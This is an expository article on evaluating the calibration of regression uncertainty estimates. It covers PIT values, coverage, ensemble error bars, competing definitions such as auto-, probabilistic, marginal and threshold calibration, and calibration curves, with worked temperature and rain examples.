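# Evaluating the calibration of uncertainty estimates in regression: definitions, recalibration methods and the limits of metrics borrowed from classification

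## What a regression model's uncertainty estimate says, and how classifiers are checked

In statistics and machine learning, regression means predicting a number from other data, such as tomorrow's temperature from today's weather maps or the mass of wood in a patch of forest from satellite images. Many regression models also output an uncertainty estimate, which may be an error bar, a range, or a probability distribution over the possible values. Calibration is the agreement between those estimates and the actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated model attaches a 90% range to each of a thousand forecasts, about nine hundred of the outcomes should fall inside their ranges. Weather forecasters have studied calibration for decades, and machine learning has a large literature on it for classifiers, which are models that choose among categories such as "rain" and "no rain". Several of the common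 checks for regression are adapted from those for classifiers, but adapting them is not straightforward because regression has several definitions of calibration, while a yes-or-no forecast has one.

### A forecast of 20 degrees, give or take 2

Suppose a model forecasts 20 °C for noon tomorrow with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the forecast is meant as a normal (Gaussian) distribution. This is the predictive distribution, the probability distribution that the model outputs for one unknown number. It can be written as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(y) is the predicted probability of a temperature no higher than y. Here F(20) is 0.5 and F(22) is about 0.84. The inverse of F gives quantiles, so the 0.9 quantile is the temperature at which F reaches 0.9, about 22.6 °C. The central 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, 16.7 to 23.3 °C. The range within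 one standard deviation of the mean, 18 to 22 °C, is the central 68.3% interval.

The thermometer reads 23 degrees at noon. The z-score is the prediction error divided by the predicted standard deviation, so it is (23 − 20)/2 = 1.5. The PIT (probability integral transform) value is F at the observed result, so it is F(23), or about 0.93. For a bell curve the two carry the same information, but the PIT value makes sense for a predictive distribution of any shape, and it also determines which intervals contain the outcome. An outcome lies inside the central 90% interval exactly when its PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95, so 23 degrees is just inside that interval. It is outside the 68.3% interval.

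A reading of 23 is ordinary under the forecast, so that one day is not enough to judge it, and the checks pool many cases. One check compares coverage, the fraction of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals (or below the stated quantiles), with the nominal level, here 90% or 68.3%. Another uses PIT values. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, state that if every forecast equals the true distribution, and that distribution is continuous, the PIT values are uniform, with as many between 0 and 0.1 as between 0.5 and 0.6. For Gaussian forecasts, the z-scores should then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Young and Keshav (2026) use this z-score check alongside coverage in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*. A standard deviation above 1 means the error bars are too narrow, which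 the literature calls overconfidence, and one below 1 means they are too wide.

### Where the error bars come from, and why they are often too narrow

A network trained in the ordinary way, to minimise squared error, outputs one number and no spread. The simplest remedy goes back to 1994 and gives the network a second output, so that for each input x it produces a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained such networks by minimising, up to a constant,

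$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

The left term favours small variances, and the right term penalises errors that are large for the given variance. For a single case with a fixed error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. A flexible network can make its errors on the training data very small, and minimising the loss then shrinks the variances to match. Errors on new data are larger, so the predicted variances are too small for them.

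An ensemble combines several networks, five by default in that paper, each trained from a different random starting point. If three members predict means of 19, 20 and 21 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 2, the combined mean is 20. The combined variance is the average of the members' variances, 4, plus the variance of their means, about 0.67, so the combined standard deviation is 2.16. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, though their lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

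A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over all its internal parameters and averages its predictions over that distribution. The exact calculation works only for simple models such as linear regression (Dai, Adhikari and Wen, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*), so neural networks rely on approximations. A popular one, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network many times with random parts switched off and uses the variance of the predictions as the uncertainty estimate.

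The worst error bars tend to come from treating disagreement between models as the whole uncertainty. In the three-member example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.82 instead of the full 2.16, because it leaves out the day-to-day noise that every member predicts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks trained on squared error on the Year Prediction MSD benchmark, and the 80% intervals contained 20% of the test outcomes.

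Young and Keshav mapped forest biomass in the Guaviare region of Colombia with several methods, including a random forest, a network with Monte Carlo dropout, XGBoost and their own attentive neural process. The random forest combines many decision trees and uses the variance across them as the uncertainty. XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence and was trained here to predict quantiles. The attentive neural process is a network that takes in nearby measurements and outputs a mean and variance. R² is the share of the variation in the outcomes that the predictions account for.

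| Method | R² on test data (log scale) | Outcomes inside the 68.3% intervals | Standard deviation of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive neural process | 0.747 | 79.1% | 1.00 |
| XGBoost | 0.737 | 65.2% | 1.41 |
| Network with dropout | 0.735 | 26.1% | 4.14 |
| Random forest | 0.724 | 19.1% | 6.96 |

The four models have nearly the same R². In the top row, the z-scores have almost exactly the right standard deviation, but the 68.3% intervals cover 79% of outcomes, and the intervals of three standard deviations cover 98.0% instead of 99.7%. Most errors are smaller than expected under a normal distribution and a few are much larger, so checking the standard deviation and checking the coverage give different results for the same forecasts.

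A wrong assumption about the shape of the error distribution does milder damage, at least in simulations. *Variational bagging* (2025) describes approximate Bayesian networks fitted to data whose errors had heavier tails than the model assumed, and their nominal 95% intervals had about 93% coverage. In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) describe the general problem as model bias, meaning that a model may be too inflexible to give every interval the right probability, just as it may be too inflexible to get every prediction right.

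### Accuracy, calibration and sharpness

Accuracy is how close the central prediction comes to the outcome. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Calibration depends on both the distributions and the outcomes. A model can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows that two forecasts can both be calibrated yet differ in sharpness. Each of its 10,000 rounds draws a number μ, representing the state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the long-run distribution of the outcomes. Both sets of PIT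 values are essentially uniform. The climatological forecast is right on average, but its standard deviation is 41% larger than the ideal forecast's, and it gives a user no way to tell one day from another. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

The constant forecast is calibrated only if it has the right width. A 50% interval wide enough to contain every observation has 100% coverage, a large calibration error in the cautious direction. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, therefore contradicts its own coverage definition when it describes the dataset mean with a very large or infinite variance as always calibrated.

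### Training, calibration and test data

Error bars look too good on the cases they were fitted to, so evaluating recalibration requires three sets of data. The training set is used to fit the model. The calibration set is used for recalibration, which adjusts the trained model's stated uncertainty (for instance, by widening all the intervals until 90% of them contain their outcomes). The test set is used to measure the result. Kuleshov and colleagues advise keeping all three distinct. Reusing the training set for recalibration would hide the miscalibration that needs correcting. Reusing the calibration set for testing is circular, because a sufficiently flexible correction can fit chance patterns in that sample and make coverage look perfect there. When data are scarce, Kuleshov and colleagues suggest splitting them into several folds and using each fold in turn as the calibration set for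 a model trained on the rest.

Test data kept in a separate file may still not be independent of the training data. Neighbouring patches of forest resemble each other, so Young and Keshav split their region into tiles of a tenth of a degree and threw out every training tile next to a test tile. A test set can also resemble the calibration set more than future cases will. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a study of classifiers, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explicitly assume that all the sets come from the same distribution. If that assumption fails, the benefit of recalibration may vanish. According to earlier research summarised in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), better calibration on familiar data does not necessarily mean better calibration on a different kind of data.

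### Checking a classifier

For a yes-or-no outcome the definition is short. Write Y = 1 if it rains and let H(X) be the forecast probability of rain. The forecasts are calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid H(X) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

In words, it rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%. A model may never output exactly 70% twice, so in practice we sort the forecasts into bins and compare each bin's average forecast with its observed frequency of rain. Here are 100 invented days in three bins.

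| Forecast probability of rain | Days | Average forecast | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 50 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal. In this example, the low bin is slightly above the diagonal, the second is below it, and the last is far below it.

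The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number by averaging the gaps, each weighted by its bin's share of the cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here n is the number of cases, |B_m| is the number in bin m, conf is the average forecast in the bin, and acc is the observed frequency. For the 100 days this gives 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. With more than two categories, Guo and colleagues bin each case by the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its top choice. In that case, acc is the fraction of top choices that were correct.

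Part of that 0.08 may be due to chance. If a forecast S for a yes-or-no event is calibrated, the variance of the outcome is S(1 − S), a fact that Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) use in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*. With 20 days at a forecast of 0.9, chance moves the observed frequency by about 0.07 (one standard deviation), so a gap of 0.20 is unlikely to be chance alone. In the middle bin the standard deviation is about 0.09, so a gap of 0.10 is weak evidence of miscalibration. Because the ECE takes absolute values, chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that if the bins get ever narrower while the number of cases in each stays bounded, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier stays above zero, at what they call a noise floor.

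The choice of bins affects the ECE. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads, using five bins. Repeating the calculation with ten bins gives about 0.18. Pavlovic also shows the classifier's version of the climatological forecast, a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. If seven pictures in ten are cats, its ECE is zero. The ECE remains in wide use, although researchers have known about these weaknesses for years.

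The procedure puts each case in exactly one bin, chosen by that case's own forecast, and this matters a great deal once the outcome is a real number. Forecasts near 0.9 are compared only with how often it rained on the days that received them. If all 100 days are pooled into a single bin, the average forecast is 0.38 and the observed frequency is 0.32. The gap of 0.06 is smaller than the earlier 0.08 because the low forecasts' underestimates partly cancel the high forecasts' overestimates. With separate bins, errors can offset each other only between days with similar forecasts.

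## Why one definition for yes-or-no outcomes becomes several for real-valued ones

A forecast of whether it will rain is a single number. If the probability of rain is 0.7, the probability of a dry day must be 0.3, so grouping days by that number groups them by the whole forecast. A temperature forecast is a probability distribution over many possible temperatures. "20 degrees, give or take 2" has the same mean as "20 degrees, give or take 5" and the same standard deviation as "8 degrees, give or take 2", so grouping days by the mean or the standard deviation alone can put very different forecasts in the same group.

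Sorting forecasts by the complete curve soon leaves too few observations in each group. Suppose a forecaster splits the temperature scale into ten ranges and gives each a probability in steps of 10%. There are 92,378 possible temperature forecasts, compared with 11 possible rain forecasts in the same steps. With twenty temperature ranges, there are about 20 million. According to *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024), this exponential growth makes the strictest definition computationally hard. Allowing only bell curves reduces the number of groups, but with means rounded to a whole degree between −10 and 30, and standard deviations rounded to half a degree between 0.5 and 5, there are still 410, more than one for each day of the year.

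A definition of calibration for regression therefore has to specify which cases to pool. It can require agreement within each group of identical forecasts, even if most groups contain one case. It can also group cases by a summary of the forecast, such as its median or variance, or pool all cases together.

### Six definitions

Y is the outcome and F is its predictive distribution, which varies from case to case. P and E denote probability and average over randomly drawn cases.

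**Auto-calibration** groups cases by the whole forecast:

$$P(Y \le y \mid F) = F(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Auto-calibration requires that, among all the days with the same forecast, such as a bell curve at 20 degrees, give or take 2, the temperatures follow that bell curve. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, credit the name to a comment by Tsyplakov from the same year. Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, proposed the same condition to machine learning as the closest match to the definition for classifiers. Auto-calibration does not require a forecaster to use all the available information, so a forecaster who gives the same distribution every day can pass if it matches the temperatures across all those days.

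**Probabilistic calibration** pools all cases and requires uniform PIT values:

$$P(F(Y) \le p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Kuleshov and colleagues use a quantile form of this definition, in which a fraction p of outcomes must fall at or below the p-quantile of their own forecasts. Subtracting one level from another gives the fraction of outcomes that must fall in the interval between the two quantiles, and this coverage is easy to estimate from test data. If F has jumps, as it does for a yes-or-no outcome, the PIT value needs some randomness. For example, an outcome at which F jumps from 0.5 to 0.75 gets a random value between those values.

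**Marginal calibration** also pools all cases, but it compares probabilities at fixed values of the outcome:

$$E[F(y)] = P(Y \le y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

If the forecasts give frost an average probability of 12%, frost must occur on 12% of days. Gneiting and colleagues interpret this as agreement between the forecast climate and the observed one.

**Threshold calibration** groups cases by the forecast probability of staying at or below some value t:

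$$P(Y \le t \mid F(t)) = F(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If t is the freezing point, "Y ≤ t" is a yes-or-no event and F(t) is its forecast probability. Threshold calibration applies the classifier's definition of calibration at every threshold.

**Conditional quantile calibration** groups cases by a predicted quantile. For continuous forecasts it requires

$$P(Y \le F^{-1}(\alpha) \mid F^{-1}(\alpha)) = \alpha \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

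Of all the days whose forecast has a 0.9 quantile of 22.6 degrees, 90% must be no warmer than that. For bell curves, this is nearly the same requirement as threshold calibration. A forecast has its median at 20 degrees exactly when F(20) is 0.5, so both definitions group the days in the same way. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, prove the equivalence for distributions that are continuous and strictly increasing on a shared range, as long as the possible forecasts can be listed one by one. They conjecture that the last condition is unnecessary.

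**Variance calibration** groups cases by the predicted variance. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of F, it requires

$$E[(Y-\mu)^2 \mid \sigma^2] = \sigma^2 \quad \text{for every predicted } \sigma^2.$$

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, adapted the definition of calibration for classifiers to regression by replacing the probability of a wrong label with the mean squared error. They objected to probabilistic calibration because it averages over the entire dataset.

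### Which definitions imply which

Auto-calibration implies all the others. If the outcomes match the forecast within every group of identical forecasts, they also match on average in any larger group made by merging them. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, set out the resulting order for real-valued outcomes. It does not include variance calibration, but the same averaging argument applies to that definition whenever the variances are finite. Under the conditions that make the threshold and quantile versions equivalent, the order is

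$$\text{auto-calibration} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{threshold and conditional quantile} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{probabilistic and marginal}.$$

None of these implications holds in reverse, and neither probabilistic nor marginal calibration implies the other. With discrete outcomes, even the middle implication can fail. Resin and colleagues construct forecasts for three ordered outcomes that are threshold calibrated but not probabilistically calibrated, and others that satisfy the conditional quantile definition but are neither probabilistically nor marginally calibrated.

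Pooling can hide a lot, as an example by Gneiting and Resin shows. The outcome is a number between 0 and 3, and a forecaster issues one of three forecasts, each a third of the time. Both the forecasts and the outcomes are spread evenly within each unit range.

| Forecast | Predicted chance of 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 | Actual frequency of 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 | Outcomes inside the central 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
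| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 35% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 80% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% | 35% |

All three forecasts are wrong, yet the 50% intervals have an average coverage of 50%, the PIT values are uniform, and the average forecast probability and overall frequency are both one third for each range. The forecasts are therefore probabilistically and marginally calibrated. This example confirmed a conjecture by Gneiting and Ranjan that the two properties together are weaker than auto-calibration. The forecasts are not threshold-calibrated, however. Forecast A gives a 62.5% probability that the outcome is at or below 1.5, but this happens in 55% of the cases where A is issued.

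Grouping forecasts by a summary leaves less room for errors to cancel, but some still can. In another example, Resin and colleagues use six equally frequent forecasts for three ordered outcomes. The forecasts are probabilistically, marginally, threshold and conditional quantile calibrated, but not auto-calibrated. Two of the six give the lowest outcome a probability of 40%, but it occurs 60% of the time after one and 20% after the other. Threshold calibration puts both in the same group, where the outcome occurs 40% of the time on average, matching the forecast probability.

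Variance calibration constrains only the mean squared error. Suppose the forecast is always a standard normal distribution and the outcome is 1 or −1 equally often. The mean squared error is 1, which matches the predicted variance, but the central 50% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.67 and never contains the outcome.

### What happens when there are only two outcomes

Resin and colleagues show that when the outcome is yes-or-no, auto-calibration, probabilistic calibration and threshold calibration all become the same condition, the usual definition of calibration for a classifier.

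Probabilistic calibration belongs on that list even though it pools every case. Gneiting and Ranjan prove the equivalence, and the PIT histogram shows why it holds. Suppose it rains on a fraction q of the days with forecast probability p. With rain at the lower end of the scale, rainy days get random PIT values between 0 and p, and dry days get values between p and 1. The histogram for these days has height q/p below p and (1 − q)/(1 − p) above it, so there is a step at p unless q equals p. Days with any other forecast have their step at a different point and cannot cancel this one. The pooled histogram is therefore flat only if q equals p for every forecast probability.

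With three ranges, each forecast has two steps, and different forecasts can have steps at the same position. In the table above, forecast A has steps at 0.5 and 0.75, forecast B at 0.25 and 0.75, and forecast C at 0.25 and 0.5. Two forecasts have a step at each position, and those steps are equal and opposite, so they cancel. With a real-valued outcome, errors can cancel in even more ways.

Some definitions remain weaker than auto-calibration even with two outcomes. Marginal calibration requires only that the average forecast equal the overall frequency of rain. Conditional quantile calibration is also weak, because a quantile of a yes-or-no forecast can take only two values, so each level α divides the days into just two groups. Forecasts of 40% and 60%, issued on equal numbers of days, satisfy it even if it rains on 20% of the days with the lower forecast and 80% of the days with the higher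 one. Resin and colleagues also consider a stricter form that accounts for the full range of possible values when a quantile is not unique, and with two outcomes that form coincides with auto-calibration.

| Definition | With a yes-or-no outcome | With a real-valued outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic calibration | Same as auto-calibration | Weaker |
| Threshold calibration | Same as auto-calibration | Weaker |
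| Conditional quantile calibration | Weaker, except in its strict form | Weaker |
| Marginal calibration | Weaker | Weaker |
| Variance calibration | Weaker | Weaker |

### The usual check for classifiers is already a weak one

A classifier with many categories has a similar problem to a regression model because its forecast, a list of probabilities, rarely repeats. Researchers commonly check only the classifier's confidence in its top choice, as Guo and colleagues did. Resin and colleagues call the resulting condition confidence calibration.

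This condition ignores the other classes. In an example from Resin and colleagues, a model always gives three classes the probabilities 40%, 30% and 30%, while their true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The model is confidence calibrated, although its top choice is not the most common class.

Confidence calibration is also weaker than auto-calibration when there are only two classes. Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 70% on half the days and 30% on the rest, and it rains on 80% of the former and 40% of the latter. Both forecasts are ten points too low. The top choice is "rain" when the forecast is 70%, which is correct 80% of the time, and "dry" when it is 30%, which is correct 60% of the time. The average accuracy is 70%, equal to the confidence, so the forecasts are confidence-calibrated but not auto-calibrated.

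These forecasts are also variance calibrated. Forecasts of 70% and 30% both have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and their mean squared errors, 0.17 and 0.25, average 0.21. For yes-or-no outcomes the two conditions are identical, because forecasts of p and 1 − p have the same variance and the same top confidence. Levi and colleagues' analogy with classification is therefore sound, but it leads to the weaker of the definitions of calibration for classifiers.

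### Four forecasters

A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows how the definitions differ for a continuous outcome. The outcome is normally distributed around a varying mean μ, and forecasts are written as N(mean, variance). The perfect forecaster, which they call ideal, issues N(μ, 1), and the climatological forecaster always issues N(0, 2). The unfocused forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is drawn as 1 or −1 with equal probability. The sign-reversed forecaster issues N(−μ, 1).

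| Definition | Perfect | Climatological | Unfocused | Sign-reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Threshold and conditional quantile calibration | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Probabilistic calibration | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Marginal calibration | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Variance calibration | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Exceedance calibration | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

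The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel. The forecast median is half a unit above μ when τ is 1 and half a unit below when τ is −1, so 69% of outcomes fall below the median in the first case and 31% in the second, which averages to 50%. The errors cancel at every other level too, because each quantile is one unit higher, relative to μ, when τ is 1 than when it is −1. The PIT values are therefore uniform. Checking variance calibration does not reveal the problem either, since the mixture always has a variance of 1.25 and the mean squared error around its centre is also 1.25.

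Marginal calibration does catch it, because the average of the forecasts has a variance of 2.5, while the outcomes have a variance of 2. Grouping by the predicted median also catches it. A median of 2 results more often from an upward distraction than a downward one, because values of μ near 1.5 are more common than values near 2.5. As a result, about 65% of the outcomes in that group fall below the median.

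The sign-reversed forecaster is much worse but still passes the marginal check, because −μ has the same distribution as μ and so the average forecast distribution is correct. When μ is 1, however, it gives an 84% probability to an outcome below zero, while the true probability is 16%. Its z-scores have a variance of 5 instead of 1, and its central 90% intervals contain about 54% of the outcomes.

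Only the bottom row of the table separates the perfect forecaster from the climatological one. For any value x, the forecast gives some probability to outcomes up to x, and the true distribution gives that same probability to outcomes up to some value. Exceedance calibration requires those values to average to x. For the climatological forecaster they average to x/√2, or about 0.71 when x is 1. The calculation needs the true distribution, which is unknown outside a simulation.

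Gneiting and colleagues also discuss a forecaster that the meteorologist Hamill devised in 2001. It issues N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) or N(μ, 1.69), each a third of the time. None of these is ever correct, but the distribution of the PIT values differs from uniform by at most 0.0032, far too little to see in a histogram of 10,000 cases. A check of variance calibration does reveal the errors, because the cases with a predicted variance of 1 have a mean squared error of 1.25, and those with a predicted variance of 1.69 have a mean squared error of 1.

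The perfect forecaster also shows that it matters how variance calibration is defined. Gneiting and Resin study a general recipe that groups cases by a summary of the forecast and requires the outcomes in each group to have the same value of that summary. The recipe works well for means and quantiles, but the perfect forecaster fails the variance version. Its predicted variance is always 1, so all cases form one group, and the outcomes in that group have a variance of 2 because μ varies. Levi and colleagues avoid this by measuring each error from that case's own predicted mean.

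### Why auto-calibration is hard to test

A bell-curve forecast of temperature gives some probability to every range, so no single reading can contradict it. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, make this point about Gaussian processes, which output a bell curve at every input. They assess calibration averaged over many inputs instead, because we can use a test set to refute a claim about average coverage.

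Testing auto-calibration directly requires many outcomes for the same forecast, and Song and colleagues note that each predicted mean and standard deviation normally has just one. Their recalibration method also uses outcomes from cases with similar forecasts, which makes the problem tractable but assumes that similar forecasts have similar errors. The difficulty disappears if a model issues only a few distinct forecasts. For the climatological forecaster, all cases form a single group, so auto-calibration is no harder to check than probabilistic calibration.

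Resin and colleagues consider auto-calibration "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" in most regression problems. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes the usual practice, which is to test conditions that auto-calibration implies. A forecaster that clearly fails any of these tests is not auto-calibrated, but one that passes may still make errors that cancel within the chosen groups. Combining several tests catches more of these errors. For example, the unfocused forecaster passes a test of its PIT values but fails one of marginal calibration, while the sign-reversed forecaster does the opposite.

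Stronger conditions are also harder to check. Probabilistic calibration needs one histogram, while threshold calibration needs a separate reliability diagram for every threshold of interest. Statisticians have proposed isotonic calibration as a compromise that is weaker than auto-calibration but stronger than threshold and quantile calibration. Informally, it allows departures from auto-calibration where the true distributions behave counterintuitively. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) recommends aiming for isotonic calibration or auto-calibration where possible, because forecasts that satisfy stronger definitions generally perform better on proper scoring rules, which assess the whole predictive distribution.

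### The same words for different definitions

Statistics and machine learning developed much of this vocabulary separately, and some terms changed meaning. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) ranks distribution calibration above threshold calibration and threshold calibration above quantile calibration. It uses "quantile calibration" to mean probabilistic calibration and "threshold calibration" to mean a stricter condition by Sahoo and colleagues, which groups cases by F(t) and requires uniform PIT values within every group. *Quantile Regularization* (2020) describes distributional calibration as a match between predicted and actual means and standard deviations, whereas Song and colleagues require the whole distribution to match.

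| Definition | Other names for it | Other uses of the same or a similar name |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Distribution calibration in Song and colleagues; canonical calibration for classifiers in Marx and colleagues | Distribution calibration "with respect to" a summary, in Resin and colleagues, groups cases only by that summary |
| Probabilistic calibration | PIT calibration in Gneiting and Resin; quantile calibration in Song and colleagues; simply "calibrated" in Kuleshov and colleagues | – |
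| Conditional quantile calibration | Quantile calibration in Resin and colleagues | Quantile calibration usually means probabilistic calibration in machine learning |
| Threshold calibration | – | The stricter condition of Sahoo and colleagues, which Gneiting and Resin call strong threshold calibration |
| Marginal calibration | – | In Marx and colleagues, the classifier's definition applied to each class separately |
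| Variance calibration | Simply "calibrated" in Levi and colleagues | The recipe of Gneiting and Resin applied to the variance, which the perfect forecaster fails |
| Confidence calibration | Perfect calibration in Guo and colleagues; top-label calibration in Marx and colleagues | In Gupta and Ramdas, top-label calibration also groups cases by which class is on top |

"Quantile calibration" is the term most likely to mislead, because it has two definitions. The unfocused forecaster is quantile calibrated under Song and colleagues' definition but not under Resin and colleagues', which differs only in making the probability conditional on the predicted quantile.

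## Checking coverage: the calibration curve and its error score

Researchers test probabilistic calibration more often than the other definitions because the test needs only one PIT value per case. To check it, Kuleshov and colleagues proposed a plot that compares observed with nominal coverage at several levels, and a score that sums the squared gaps between them.

### From ten PIT values to a curve

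The noon forecast of 20 degrees, give or take 2, had a PIT value of 0.93 when the thermometer read 23. Suppose nine other days gave PIT values of 0.02, 0.04, 0.11, 0.28, 0.47, 0.66, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.99. For each level p, the share of these ten days with a PIT value at or below p is the share of outcomes at or below the p-quantile of their own forecasts. This share should be close to p.

| Nominal level p | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
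|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days at or below p | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Observed share | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The calibration curve plots the observed share against the nominal level, and for calibrated forecasts it lies near the diagonal. It resembles a classifier's reliability diagram, except that a day can count at several levels instead of falling in a single bin. The day with a PIT value of 0.02 counts at all ten levels, and the day with 0.93 counts only at the last. Neighbouring points share most of their data, so they tend to deviate from the diagonal in the same direction.

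A PIT histogram shows the same values without accumulating them. With five equal bins, the ten days give counts of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 4, where a calibrated model would average 2 in each. *Adding Uncertainty to Neural Network Regression Tasks in the Geosciences* (2021) traces this use of PIT values to the statistician Dawid in 1984. The histogram makes the type of error easier to see, but its shape depends on the choice of bins. The curve needs no bins because it can use every PIT value as a level.

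### Too narrow, too wide or shifted

In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) list the typical histogram shapes, which are a U when the forecast distributions are too narrow, a hump when they are too wide, and a tilt when they are biased. The table shows how the calibration curve changes when outcomes are normally distributed and the forecast is a normal distribution that is wrong in one respect.

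| Fault in the forecast | PIT histogram | Observed share at 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Coverage of the central 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation half the right size | U | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Standard deviation twice the right size | Hump | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 99.9% |
| Mean one standard deviation too high | Highest at the left | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 74% |
| Mean one standard deviation too low | Highest at the right | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 74% |

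When the distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes fall beyond the extreme quantiles on both sides, so the curve runs above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones, as it does for the ten days. Distributions that are too wide produce the opposite pattern. A shift in the distributions moves the whole curve to one side of the diagonal. For example, if the forecasts are too warm, most temperatures fall in the lower part of their distributions and the curve lies above the diagonal.

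These shapes suggest a cause but don't prove it. Suppose the forecasts have the right standard deviation, but their means are one standard deviation too high all summer and one too low all winter. Over the year, 20% of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile and 20% above the 0.9 quantile. The curve looks as if the error bars were too narrow, but the fault is a seasonal bias.

### Bias that central intervals hide

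Another version of the plot shows the observed coverage of central intervals (10%, 20% and wider) on the vertical axis. The curve then lies above the diagonal along its whole length if the intervals are too wide, and below it if they are too narrow. Chung, Char and colleagues (2021) read their plots this way in *Uncertainty Toolbox*, a paper on a software library for such checks. They trained one network per loss function on 200 simulated points. The intervals were mostly too wide for the network trained on log-likelihood and too narrow for the networks trained on three other losses.

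A central interval treats a miss above and a miss below alike, so a bias can disappear from this plot. Suppose the forecast is always 20 degrees, give or take 2, and the actual temperature behaves like the warmer of two independent draws from that distribution. The temperatures then average 21.1 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.65, so the forecast is too cold and also a little too wide. Both draws fall at or below the p-quantile with probability p², so that is the observed share. The central interval of nominal coverage c has an actual coverage of

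$$\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{1-c}{2}\right)^2 = c.$$

Every central interval has exactly the right coverage. The central 90% interval misses 10% of outcomes, but 9.75% are above it and only 0.25% below. The error shows up in the one-sided levels, since only 25% of outcomes fall below the predicted median, rather than 50%. The central intervals would mislead someone who orders stock or builds a flood wall, because they care about only one side.

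### One curve, several scores

Kuleshov and colleagues reduce the one-sided curve to a number. They choose m levels p₁ to p_m, write p̂_j for the observed share at level p_j, and compute the coverage calibration error

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,(p_j-\hat p_j)^2.$$

They set every weight w_j to 1 in their experiments. Doing the same for the ten days gives an error score of 0.13. They also suggest weights proportional to the number of outcomes at or below each level, so that intervals with little data matter less. But those counts grow with p, so for a roughly calibrated model, an error at the 0.9 quantile counts nine times as much as an equal error at the 0.1 quantile.

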